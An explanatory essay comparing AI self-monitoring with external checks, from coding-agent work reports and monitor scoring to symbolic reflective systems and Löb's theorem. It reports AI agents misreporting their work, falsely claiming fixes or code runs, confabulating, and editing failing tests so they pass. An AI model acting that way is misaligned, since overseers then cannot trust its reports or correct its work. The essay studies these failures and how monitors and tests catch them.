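# How reliable is an AI system's self-monitoring compared with external checking?

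## What self-checks and external checks are, and how they are scored

Self-monitoring is any assessment an AI system makes of its own state or actions, such as whether an answer is right, a job is complete, or it followed its instructions. External checking is assessment by something else, such as another model, a test, a proof checker, a tool that reads the system's internal numbers, or a person. Self-checks are always available and take fewer resources than external checks, so the practical question is when people can do without external checks.

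Coding agents show the difference between self-checks and external checks. A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the term *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses for the program that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps calling it until the task ends. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a user asked an agent to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added set-up calls and wrote that these ensured the tables would exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after that. The routine was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

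Other checks could have caught this sooner. A test suite could have started the server on an empty database and checked for the tables. A second model could have read the new routine alongside the log of what the agent ran. The engineer could have restarted the server before accepting the work; something close to this did happen, but only afterward. The case was not isolated. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

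### How a language model comes to describe itself

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token the network holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list and leaves the rest in place. In the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give of the standard design, a layer turns the stream x into

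x + A(x) + M(x + A(x))

where A is attention and M is a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is the part that matters here, because it moves information between tokens. It weighs up the earlier tokens and adds a mixture of their numbers to the current one.

When an agent writes a fix and then reports "this fixes the problem", the layers producing the report can use numbers computed while writing the fix, as well as the words of the fix. Any self-knowledge beyond what the agent could get by rereading has to come from those numbers. Access to them is limited because each layer reads only what earlier tokens held at the layer just below it, so the early layers of a report cannot use the late stages of the earlier computation. Each attention head also reads only a compressed version of these numbers.

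Having such a route doesn't guarantee that a model's self-reports are accurate. The model's weights come from training on text and then on responses that people or other models rated well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) points out that this later training usually rewards accurate statements about the outside world, not about the model. No component checks the sentence "I ran the tests" against whether the tests ran. Some older symbolic systems did have a causal connection between the system and its self-description, so that a change in either one changed the other.

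*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) uses two terms from psychology, "object level" for reasoning about the task and "meta level" for reasoning about that reasoning. A language model uses the same weights for both, so if it misreads a database routine while writing it, there is a fair chance it will misread it again while reviewing it.

### Access, accuracy, willingness

A self-report can be wrong because of a failure of access, meaning that the information never reached the process that writes the report. One example is temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the number itself never enters the network's layers. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four GPT and Gemini models to write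 a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, largely regardless of the real setting, because they were judging the style of the text.

A self-report can be inaccurate even when the system has the information it needs. In one session studied by Yang and colleagues, an agent added four to-do files to six existing ones, then reported that the count had gone from 6 to 14. That error is easier to catch than confabulation, in which a report sounds sincere but was not caused by what it describes. Barez and colleagues attribute confabulation to training, in which models learn how people explain their reasoning. Models can then reproduce that pattern regardless of the computation they performed, for instance by giving a derivation for an answer they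 had memorised.

Willingness is whether the model discloses what it could report. It is hard to isolate because an agent that doesn't report a failure may not have noticed it. *Truthgate* (2026) avoids this problem by design. A small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on coding tasks, some of which were impossible because one test contradicted the others. The host computer kept a record that the agent could not edit. If the agent declared itself done after seeing failing tests or altering them, it had already seen the evidence, so the only question was whether its report admitted this.

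The agent disclosed the failure in all 36 runs, though with so few runs the true rate of hiding could still be about 8%. The prompt affected what the agent submitted. When it forbade test edits and told the agent to say so if the tests could not all pass, the agent reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, the agent submitted "done" in 4 of 12 runs and disclosed the problem in the accompanying report. Only one very small model was tested, so the result is weak evidence about stronger ones.

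*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour. It argues that current models use tools so well that a failure to report reflects unwillingness rather than inability. That seems only partly right, because an outside judge decides what counts as misbehaviour, and a model that can use the tool may not classify its own conduct the same way.

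These failures all look alike to someone reading the self-report, but they need different remedies. Rewarding honesty doesn't help if the model lacks the relevant information, and giving it better access to that information doesn't help if it withholds what it has. A self-report that mentions no problems is therefore weak evidence that the system has none. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-report alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.

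### Checks in order of independence

The list below runs from the least independent check, which shares the most with the agent, to the most independent ones, which share the least. This order does not rank the checks by accuracy.

| Check | What it works from | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same reply | The conversation and the model's internal numbers | Everything |
| A later question in the same conversation | The same, plus the finished work | Weights, history and earlier claims |
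| A fresh copy of the same model | The task, the patch or the log, as text | Weights |
| A different model | The same text | Possibly similar training |
| An activation decoder | Internal numbers at chosen layers and tokens | Often its starting weights |
| An executable test or proof checker | The program or the formal proof | Nothing, if the agent cannot edit it |
| A human | Anything, within the time available | Nothing, apart from reliance on the agent's report |

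Independent checks matter because a model's errors repeat. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. The model submitted a patch in all 250 runs, and 44% of the patches passed the project's tests. On 19 tasks all five patches failed, and the patches for each of these tasks tended to resemble one another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that agreement among a model's decision to submit, its consistency and its self-assessment adds little evidence, because all three come from the process being evaluated.

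When a model is questioned later in the same conversation, its earlier claim is also still in the transcript, which creates pressure to stay consistent. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a model falsely claimed to have executed some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. Giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the model removes this pressure, but the copy still has the same weights and any bias towards its own work. It also lacks access to the activations behind the original answer, so it has no more information than an outside checker reading the same transcript.

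A transcript monitor is a model that looks for misconduct by reading what another model wrote and did. It may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The monitor has no access to anything the other model left out of the text.

An activation decoder reads a model's internal numbers rather than its text, and turns them into a score or a description in words. The simplest kind averages the numbers over one set of prompts, subtracts the average over a contrasting set, and uses the difference as a direction. The further a new input lies along that direction, the higher its score. Barez and colleagues cite a case where such a detector almost perfectly picked out the inputs that triggered a model's hidden bad behaviour. But a high score shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it. Decoders that produce descriptions have a worse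 problem, because they tend to reconstruct the input text and guess from that. Many of them are also built from copies of the model they read, so the table classifies them by what they read, not by their origin.

The results of tests and proof checks don't depend on how confident the agent sounds. A test runs the program on particular inputs, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Both can pass even when they check the wrong thing. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to a different branch from the one the user's request tracked. A test is also independent only while the agent cannot rewrite it. In the version of *Truthgate* that did not forbid editing tests, the agent changed the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs.

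Human reviewers can check anything, including whether the request made sense. But they often read little besides the agent's report, and then they repeat its mistakes in their own assessment.

### Misses, false alarms, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a checker gives five patches a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and someone later finds out which ones work.

| Patch | Suspicion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
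| A | 0.9 | fails |
| B | 0.6 | works |
| C | 0.4 | fails |
| D | 0.2 | works |
| E | 0.1 | works |

If the team holds back everything above 0.5, it stops A and B. B is a good patch, so stopping it is a false alarm, and C is a miss. A cut-off of 0.3 would also catch C. With more patches, a lower cut-off generally means fewer misses but more false alarms.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores the checker without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one. The two bad patches and three good ones here form six pairs. A outranks all three good patches, and C outranks D and E but not B, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

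Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a checker is 90% confident in each of a hundred patches, about ninety should work. If confidence is one minus suspicion, the average confidence in the table is 56%, close to the 60% of patches that work. Halving every suspicion score would raise average confidence to 78%, which is far too high, but the AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the order of the patches would not change. Conversely, a checker that gives every patch 60% confidence is calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for choosing which patches to inspect.

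Real self-checks can fail on both measures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had fresh agents judge patches from the same underlying model on 100 software tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the patches succeeded. Their AUROC was 0.58, with an uncertainty range that includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.55.

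Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their confidence, but GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on good patches as on bad ones. This improved its calibration but not its ranking of good patches above bad ones. A routine statistical correction, fitted to known outcomes, fixed GPT's calibration far better than the new prompt did. Poor calibration is therefore less serious than poor ranking, at least where outcomes are known, because rescaling the scores can fix calibration but can't improve their order.

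How much a miss or a false alarm matters depends on what happens after the check. Shakarian describes a system in which just under half of the error warnings were right (a precision of 0.488), but overall accuracy still reached 88% because a warning only sent the problem to a stronger model. The instructions given to a checker also matter a lot. Yang and colleagues built a transcript monitor on GPT-6 Astra that missed 13% of the unfaithful claims when told which kinds of false claim to look for, and 40% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

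### Accurate, and more accurate than an outsider

A self-report can be accurate and still add nothing to what an outside observer could report. Song and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

A self-report would be special if it drew on privileged access, meaning information about itself that a system can use and an outsider with the same visible evidence cannot. Hunger is the usual human example, since you know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to rely on your face or your word. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, define privileged access strictly. An observer who has only the model's input and output texts must be unable to recover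 the reported quantity reliably, and the model must be able to because its internal states encode it. Song and colleagues instead require the model's process to be more reliable than any process available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) favours Song's definition because a model drawing conclusions from its own transcript is doing what any reader could do.

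The temperature experiment fails both versions of the test, because models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova thinks the problem is general, since a language model's self-reports rest on public text that would equally support claims about another system. However, *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models, after some training, predict their own behaviour better than a second model can. Barez and colleagues think the evidence so far shows that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but does not show that it is reliable.

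Any experiment on self-monitoring raises two questions: is the self-report accurate, and is it more accurate than an outsider's judgement? The answers can differ within one study. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compared several ways of catching misbehaviour by a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Simply asking the model gave a mean AUROC of 0.776, well above guessing, but a more capable outside model reading the transcripts reached 0.828. An activation decoder reached 0.796. Training the same weights to answer questions about the model in a separate "observer" role raised the AUROC to 0.907, whereas two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647.

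The study interprets that last gap as evidence of privileged access, and it probably is some evidence. But both trained outsiders also did worse than the outside model without that training, so part of the gap may come from training that suited them poorly.

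## Symbolic systems built to inspect themselves

From the 1970s onward, researchers built programs that reported on themselves using the same data structures that drove their behaviour. These were symbolic systems, in which a programmer chose each structure to stand for something, such as a variable, a rule or a goal. Language models don't work this way, but the older systems show what it takes to make self-reports accurate by construction, and how much can still go wrong when they are.

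### 3-Lisp: the interpreter's state as data

An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. At each moment it holds an expression to evaluate, an environment (a table of names and their values) and a continuation (what to do with the result). Normally the program being run cannot access any of these. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, described 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp that gives programs this access.

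Lisp suits the purpose because Lisp programs are lists, and lists are also the data they work on. 3-Lisp adds what Smith calls reflective procedures. When a program calls one, the procedure runs at the level of the interpreter and receives the interpreter's current environment and continuation as ordinary data. It can read and change them, then resume the program.

Suppose an invoicing program has set `price` to 4 and `quantity` to 3, and is about to multiply them and print the result. A reflective procedure called at this point receives an environment with those two values and a continuation that amounts to "multiply, then print". If the procedure resumes the program without changing anything, the program prints 12. If it first changes `quantity` to 5, the program prints 20. If it discards the continuation, nothing prints. The interpreter continues from whatever the procedure hands back,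 so a false description of the state would produce wrong behaviour.

Smith set three requirements for a system of this kind. A full description of the computation's state must be available at any point. The system must be able to resume from that description, even if the description has been changed. The procedures that do the inspecting must also be open to inspection, to any depth. The third requirement leads to an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. A finite machine can still provide the tower, because all but a few of the levels run only the standard interpreter, and the software can create a level when a program needs it.

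A practical implementation runs a faster, hidden interpreter instead of the tower, and builds the description of its state on request. By Smith's definition, a reflective procedure receives the state that would have existed if the machine had been running the explicit model of the interpreter all along. The description is therefore accurate only if the hidden interpreter and the explicit model agree at every point where a program might inspect the state. Making them agree is ordinary programming work, and people make mistakes in it. Smith's thesis included an implementation in its appendix, and *3-Lisp* (1986), a post on the discussion network Usenet, called it too full of bugs to be really useful. This is only one user's remark, but the accuracy of the description depends on the implementation being correct.

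Smith also pointed out that even code without bugs often omits the principles that hold a program together. For that reason, explaining why 3-Lisp was designed the way it was took most of a year, although the first working version took only a few weeks to write. 3-Lisp can show what it is doing at any moment, but it can't show what its design is for unless someone writes that in too.

### Maes's argument, step by step

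Maes, in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, turned the idea into a general argument in 1987. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A system is causally connected to its domain if its internal structures and the domain are linked so that a change in either leads to a corresponding change in the other.
2. A causally connected system therefore always has an accurate representation of its domain.
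3. A reflective system contains structures that represent aspects of itself, and it is causally connected to those aspects.
4. So a reflective system always has an accurate representation of itself, and its behaviour always complies with that representation.

Maes illustrates causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm. If something pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves to match. For the outside world, "always accurate" holds only if the stored position starts out right and the link never breaks. If the stored angle starts 10 degrees too high and someone pushes the arm up by 30 degrees, the stored angle also goes up by 30 and is still 10 degrees too high. Sensors can also fail, and motors can slip.

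Maes has a better answer for how a system can represent itself accurately. Most of the reflective languages of the time used a meta-circular interpreter, which is an interpreter written in the language it interprets. This interpreter both runs the program and serves as the program's representation of itself, so there is no separate representation that could become inaccurate. This is much stronger than a link between two separate things, and the argument seems right where it applies.

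It can't apply at every level, though, because an interpreter written in its own language still needs something to run it. In Maes's own language, 3-KRS, every object has a meta-object, which holds the methods for printing the object, inheriting information, creating new instances and so on. For each operation, a hidden interpreter checks whether the meta-object specifies a non-standard method. If so, the interpreter runs that method. Otherwise, it uses its own built-in code, which is supposed to give the same result as the standard method in the meta-object. So the description in the meta-object determines the behaviour only where someone has changed it. The rest of the time, which is probably most of it, the description's accuracy depends on two pieces of code matching, as it does in 3-Lisp.

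The conclusion also goes further than the premises support, because the structures represent only certain aspects of the system. If an interpreter doesn't store how long each step took, its self-representation contains no errors about timing, but it can't be used to answer questions about timing either. 3-KRS covers more than its predecessors, since its meta-objects hold everything about an object that the language makes available. That is a complete account of how the language handles the object, but it doesn't show whether the program does its job well.

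Accuracy is also harder to guarantee for more useful self-descriptions. A user might want a system to state that a calculation will stay within a time limit. In what Maes calls declarative reflection, the self-representation consists of such statements about the system, and the interpreter has to find a way of working that makes them true. Adding the statement "this will finish in two seconds" does not by itself make the calculation faster. Maes considered it an open question how far such systems could be built. The guarantee is therefore strongest for low-level descriptions, such as "the interpreter is about to apply this rule to these data".

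Low-level descriptions are still useful. In one of Maes's examples, a programmer wants to trace a system that works by applying rules. Without reflection, the programmer has to alter the interpreter or rewrite every rule so that it prints a message when used. A reflective system needs only one extra rule, which prints whichever rule has the highest priority, along with the data that match its conditions. The trace is reliable because the extra rule reads the same priorities that the system uses to choose which rule to apply next.

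### Truth maintenance: looking up the reasons for a belief

Reflection gives a program access to what it is doing now. To answer "why do you believe this?", a system also needs a record of how it reached that belief. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described a module that keeps such a record. It attaches a justification to each stored statement, or "belief", and works out which beliefs the recorded justifications currently support. Doyle later called this "reason maintenance", a more apt name because the module tracks which beliefs were computed from which others and cannot independently check whether they are true.

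A justification can cite other beliefs or the absence of a belief, which allows default assumptions such as "the server is up, since there is no report that it is down". To explain a belief, the system looks up its justification, then the justifications of the beliefs cited there, and continues until it reaches premises, which depend on nothing else. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes the result as a tree with the belief at the root and premises at the leaves. The justifications must not be circular, because two beliefs could then keep justifying each other after their independent support was gone.

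Suppose a truth maintenance system had stored the beliefs of the coding agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables, along with a rule that A and B together imply C.

| Belief | Justification | At first | After B is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The set-up routine runs when the server starts | Premise | Held | Held |
| B. The set-up routine creates the tables | Premise | Held | Not held |
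| C. The tables exist once the server has started | A and B | Held | Not held |

When asked why it holds C, the system returns A and B. The user then restarts the server and finds the tables missing, which contradicts C. Because the justifications for C lead back to A and B, the system can trace the error to those two premises without searching everything else it has stored, but it has no basis for choosing between them. Someone checks the log, sees that the routine did run, and withdraws B. The system then relabels every belief that depended on B, so C loses its support while A stays.

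If the system had a second justification for C, such as an administrator having created the tables by hand, C would stay. Without one, the system has no reason to hold C, but that does not make C false.

Before the restart, the system accurately explained that it believed C because of A and B, but C was wrong because one of those premises was wrong. It took an outside event, the restart, to expose the error.

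The rule that connects A and B to C could also be at fault, for example because another program deletes the tables a second later. In the standard interface that McAllester describes, users can change the premises between queries but can never remove a rule once it is added. The system traces a contradiction to both premises and rules, but it can withdraw only premises, so a bad rule would lead it to withdraw good ones.

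These systems can also miss conclusions that follow from what they have stored, because the usual method looks at one rule at a time. If the stored rules are "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q", Q must be true whether or not P is. But while P is unknown, neither rule yields Q by itself, so the system answers "unknown". McAllester presents this as a trade for speed, because with rules in a suitable form the method takes time proportional to their total size, and no efficient method is expected to find every consequence. This weakness is fairly harmless in a self-check, since the system leaves out a belief it could have had and "unknown" is a separate answer from "no".

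### Meta-AQUA: explaining a failure of reasoning

A truth maintenance system records reasons but does little to improve the reasoning. Meta-AQUA was an attempt to improve the reasoning as well. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) describes it as a program that reads short stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. Another program generates the stories and supplies them already analysed, so Meta-AQUA doesn't have to deal with raw English.

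Meta-AQUA keeps a trace of its reasoning while it works on a story. It treats three kinds of event as signs of failure. A contradiction occurs when an outcome differs from what the program expected, an impasse when it tries to form an expectation and can't, and a surprise when something happens that it had formed no expectation about. When an explanation fails, the program passes the trace to a separate learning component, which searches a library of patterns for one that resembles the trace. Each pattern links a type of failure to its likely cause and to something the program should learn.

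The 2011 paper illustrates this with a person who calls a new acquaintance Bill when his name is John. The symptom is the clash between the two names. The cause might be that the person stored "John" under cues that didn't come up in the conversation. The matching goal is to store the name under better cues. In Meta-AQUA, a planner would then choose learning methods to achieve that goal and change the program's background knowledge, so similar stories should no longer cause the same failure.

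This self-diagnosis is detailed but narrow. Meta-AQUA has no model of what its background knowledge contains, so it can't answer questions about which tasks it is good at. It also has no measure of confidence while working, so it can't estimate whether it is getting close to an answer. An accurate trace of each step doesn't provide either kind of information, and a user deciding whether to rely on a system would usually want both.

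### MIDCA and the herbicide failure

MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, adds this kind of diagnosis to an agent that acts. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) presents the first demonstration of its full cycle. At the object level, the agent perceives its surroundings, interprets them, checks whether it has met its goals, chooses new goals, plans and acts. After each of these phases, the meta level runs its own complete cycle on the record of what just happened.

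The record, or trace, alternates between mental states and mental actions:

s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …

Each state s lists the current goal, the waiting goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies found, any explanations produced, and the last action taken. Each a is a mental action such as Plan or Explain. An expectation about the agent's own reasoning specifies what should be in memory before and after one of these actions. For example, if there is a goal before Plan runs, there should be a plan afterward.

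In the test case, the agent looks after a garden, where it has to kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. An invasive plant grows in one square of the grid and a native plant in the next. The agent's model of spraying includes effects only on the square it aims at. When it sprays the invasive plant, the native plant dies too.

The agent observes a dead plant where it expected a living one, and looks for an explanation. If it had seen another gardener spraying nearby, that would have been one. There is no other gardener, so the attempt produces nothing. At this point the meta level finds a mismatch with one of its expectations:

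(a discrepancy in memory, Explain, an explanation in memory)

Explain ran but produced no explanation for the discrepancy. MIDCA then retrieves a matching pattern from its library. According to this pattern, the agent can fail to explain the loss of a native plant when it has used the spray, no other agent is near, and its knowledge of spraying is incomplete. The incomplete knowledge is the condition to remedy, so MIDCA adopts the goal of learning a better model of spraying.

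The meta-level planner produces a one-step plan to run FOIL, a learning program, on examples from failed plans. If the spray killed a plant directly to the north, FOIL infers that spraying a square also affects the square to its north. MIDCA adds this effect to its model, and the object level continues with the improved model.

Besides learning, MIDCA can switch to a different planning method when it fails to find a plan. It can also replace the goal with an easier one that serves the same purpose, or pass a goal to another agent when it predicts that it will fail.

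The agent first detected the problem in the garden by seeing the dead plant. The meta level then found that the agent's reasoning had failed to explain it. That check tests only whether an explanation is present. If the agent had wrongly blamed another gardener, the explanation in memory would have met the expectation, and the meta level would have found nothing to correct.

Cox and colleagues tested MIDCA on a 10-by-10 grid with randomly placed plants. They compared a learning agent with a standard agent that sprayed every invasive plant regardless of its neighbours. Each experiment ran 100 random trials at each problem size from 1 to 20 goals, for a total of 2,000 trials. With three native plants for every invasive one, the learning agent achieved a clearly larger share of its goals. With a 60:40 mix it still did better, but by less, because fewer native plants stood next to invasive ones.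 Neither agent could achieve every goal, because some invasive plants were impossible to kill without also killing a native one.

The experiment shows that the whole cycle works, but not how much the self-monitoring contributed. The standard agent had no self-monitoring, but it also couldn't learn or turn down harmful goals, and either ability might account for much of the gain. A fairer comparison would use an agent that updated its model of spraying after every bad outcome, without any meta level. Cox and colleagues consider such a comparison problematic because they count deliberate learning as a form of metacognition. Their definition may be reasonable, but it leaves the benefit of monitoring unmeasured. The diagnosis also came from a pattern that was already in the library and closely fitted this failure, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle failures that no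 one anticipated.

### What an accurate record guarantees

As long as the interpreter works, a record of this kind guarantees that the recorded step happened. The invoicing program did have `quantity` set to 3, belief C did rest on A and B, and Explain did run without producing anything.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the premises are true. If MIDCA's perception misclassified a native plant as invasive, the trace would accurately record a goal to kill it and a sound plan for doing so.

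It also doesn't cover events that the trace leaves out. MIDCA's seven items include the current plan but not the alternatives the planner rejected, so the trace can't show whether the agent overlooked a safer one. A reflective system can even remove evidence without making its self-description inaccurate. After a 3-Lisp procedure changes `quantity` from 3 to 5, the environment correctly shows 5 but contains no record of the earlier value. Finding out what happened requires a separate history, preferably one that the system can't edit, like the host computer's record in *Truthgate*.

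Wrong or missing expectations are another source of error. The 2011 paper on Meta-AQUA also describes the Meta-Cognitive Loop, an add-on monitoring module for other programs. The host program supplies the expectations, for instance that a robot will arrive within ten seconds of the command "go to location X". A robot on thick carpet might take twelve seconds and set off a false alarm. If a robot arrives in eight seconds but knocks over a lamp on the way, the module raises no alarm unless the host program supplied an expectation about lamps.

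A system has a harder time noticing a fault in its own interpreter. If the interpreter adds numbers wrongly, the program gets wrong sums and the record contains them. Any check that runs on the same interpreter may repeat the mistake. Running the program on a separately written interpreter would probably reveal it. The system can't solve this by proving itself sound, because Löb's theorem in logic limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

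None of this gives a symbolic system privileged access to itself. Anyone with a copy of the record can look up the same justification and get the same answer. This helps oversight, because an outsider can repeat the system's self-check and then test the premises and expectations it relied on.

### A neural network's log has no labels

A neural network can meet part of this standard. Software can log every activation, or number the network computes on the way to its output, and changing one can change what the network computes next. Such a log records the network's steps at least as accurately as a MIDCA trace records its system's, and far more completely.

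The log has no labels for what its values represent. A 3-Lisp environment pairs the name `quantity` with the value 3, whereas an entry in an activation log might give the value 0.37 for position 803 at layer 14 for the 212th token. No programmer decided what position 803 would stand for. Training set the weights that produce the number, and a single position can contribute to many unrelated computations.

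Labels in symbolic systems can be ambiguous. Maes gives the example of an object that represents a book and has a slot called "Author", which could hold either the person who wrote the book or the programmer who created the object. 3-KRS avoids the confusion by keeping facts about the book in the object and facts about the object in its meta-object. Still, the interpreter uses the label when it finds the value 3 by looking up the name `quantity`. When researchers use a decoder to label a network's activations, the network doesn't use that label, so the label is a hypothesis about what the activations do and needs testing.

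A language model could also confabulate an explanation of its reasoning even if its activations were logged perfectly, because it doesn't consult the log when someone asks. A truth maintenance system, by contrast, answers "why?" by reading its stored justifications.

### Adding explicit monitors to learned components

Some recent work tries to recover part of the older guarantee by putting explicit monitors around components that learn. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general blueprint for human-like minds that draws on several symbolic architectures. The blueprint's modules include long-term memories that change through learning and a working memory that holds the agent's current goals and situation. The proposal gives each module a buffer in working memory that holds information about the module's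 state, such as that a memory retrieval has failed. It also adds a memory of past episodes and a way to represent imagined situations separately from the real one.

Unlike MIDCA, this design has no separate meta level. The same machinery reasons about the task and about the agent's own reasoning, and it can use only what is in working memory. It can't inspect the contents of long-term memory, a restriction Laird and colleagues accept because it keeps processing efficient and fits models of how the brain stores memories. As a result, the agent can notice that a retrieval failed but can't look through long-term memory to find out why. Because the same machinery does both jobs, a bad reasoning habit can also affect the self-check along with the original task.

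In one of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves the word "tripe". The buffers indicate that the word is uncommon, yet very familiar. The agent infers that "tripe" was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle and discards it. If the buffers work properly, the signals are an accurate record of what the memory modules returned, but the inference is only a plausible guess, since the word could be familiar for another reason, such as an earlier wrong guess. In another example, a robot opens and closes the refrigerator door for every item it puts away. After its instructor says that it needs to improve, it recalls the episode, notices the repetition and learns to leave the door open between items. The robot's episodic memory made an accurate review possible, but it needed the instructor to point out that there was something to review.

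The same issue is more serious for monitors of neural networks, because the monitor is often a neural network too. In one design that Shakarian surveys, a network fills in a Sudoku grid, a second network marks the digits that look wrong, and a symbolic solver replaces them. The solver follows the rules of Sudoku exactly, but the second network is a black box. If it overlooks a wrong digit, the solver has to treat that digit as given, so the finished grid can still contain errors even though the solver is reliable.

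Other designs use explicit rules. One trains many additional models on the same task as the main model, then learns which models' disagreement with it tends to signal an error. Others check a model's output against requirements written by people or constraints learned from the training data. With a rule, people can inspect the reason for a warning. The system that passes doubtful problems to a stronger model also sends it the rule that fired.

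Different parts of such a system therefore come with different assurances.

| Component | What the record establishes | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | The output it gave | Whether the output is right |
| Learned error detector | The score it gave | Whether high scores go with errors |
| Explicit error rule | Which rule fired, and on what conditions | Whether the rule picks out real errors |
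| Symbolic solver | Which steps it took | Whether its inputs were right |
| Process-state buffer | That a retrieval failed or succeeded | Whether the retrieved item is correct |

The old guarantee still applies to an explicit rule, but only to the rule's own operation. If the rule is "warn when models 3 and 7 both disagree with the main model", people can confirm from a log that the models disagreed and that the warning followed. To find out whether such disagreements indicate errors, they have to count misses and false alarms on cases with known outcomes, as they would for any other checker.

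Even a very accurate warning may not help much by itself. Shakarian cites a theoretical result that, in some classification problems, a monitor can detect errors very reliably and simple relabelling still cannot improve overall accuracy. One reason is that if a picture could show any of a hundred animals, learning that "otter" is wrong still leaves ninety-nine options.

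## What a system can and cannot prove about itself

A symbolic system with a causal connection to its own reasoning can record every step correctly and still reach false conclusions, because one of its rules may be wrong. It would help if the system could prove that its rules never lead to a false conclusion, but Löb's theorem, published in 1955, implies that no consistent system can prove this about itself if it is strong enough to reason about its own proofs.

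### Löb's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Call the system T, and write T ⊢ P for "T proves P". A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "P has a proof in T" becomes a statement about numbers. Write that statement as □P. The theorem requires three conditions:

1. If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P.
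2. T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. T ⊢ □P → □□P.

Under the first condition, whenever T proves something, it can also prove that a proof exists. The second lets T combine proofs, and the third is a version of the first that T can prove about itself. Peano arithmetic meets all three, as do the usual stronger systems, including standard set theory. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

In words, T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true" only if T can already prove P.

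The proof uses Kurt Gödel's technique for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, there is a sentence C that amounts to "if C has a proof in T, then P", and T can prove this equivalence: T ⊢ C ↔ (□C → P). Now assume that T ⊢ □P → P.

1. The equivalence gives T ⊢ C → (□C → P). Conditions 1 and 2 turn this into T ⊢ □C → (□□C → □P).
2. Condition 3 gives T ⊢ □C → □□C, so T ⊢ □C → □P.
3. With the assumption, this becomes T ⊢ □C → P.
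4. But □C → P is equivalent to C, so T ⊢ C.
5. By condition 1, T ⊢ □C. Together with line 3, this gives T ⊢ P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 has a proof in T, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 has no proof in T", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent, in which case it proves every statement.

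If T is consistent, there are statements it can't prove, and for each such statement P, it can't prove □P → P either. T therefore can't prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. Better self-inspection doesn't help, because condition 1 already ensures that whenever T proves P, it also proves that P is provable. Once T has proved P, it can conclude P without that principle, so the theorem rules out only a general guarantee given in advance for proofs not yet found.

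### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

An agent would need such a guarantee to approve another agent whose decisions it can't foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will be more capable, so the agent can't predict its actions. Fallenstein and Soares, who worked on the problem soon afterward, called reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection". The agent would like to argue as follows:

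1. If the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

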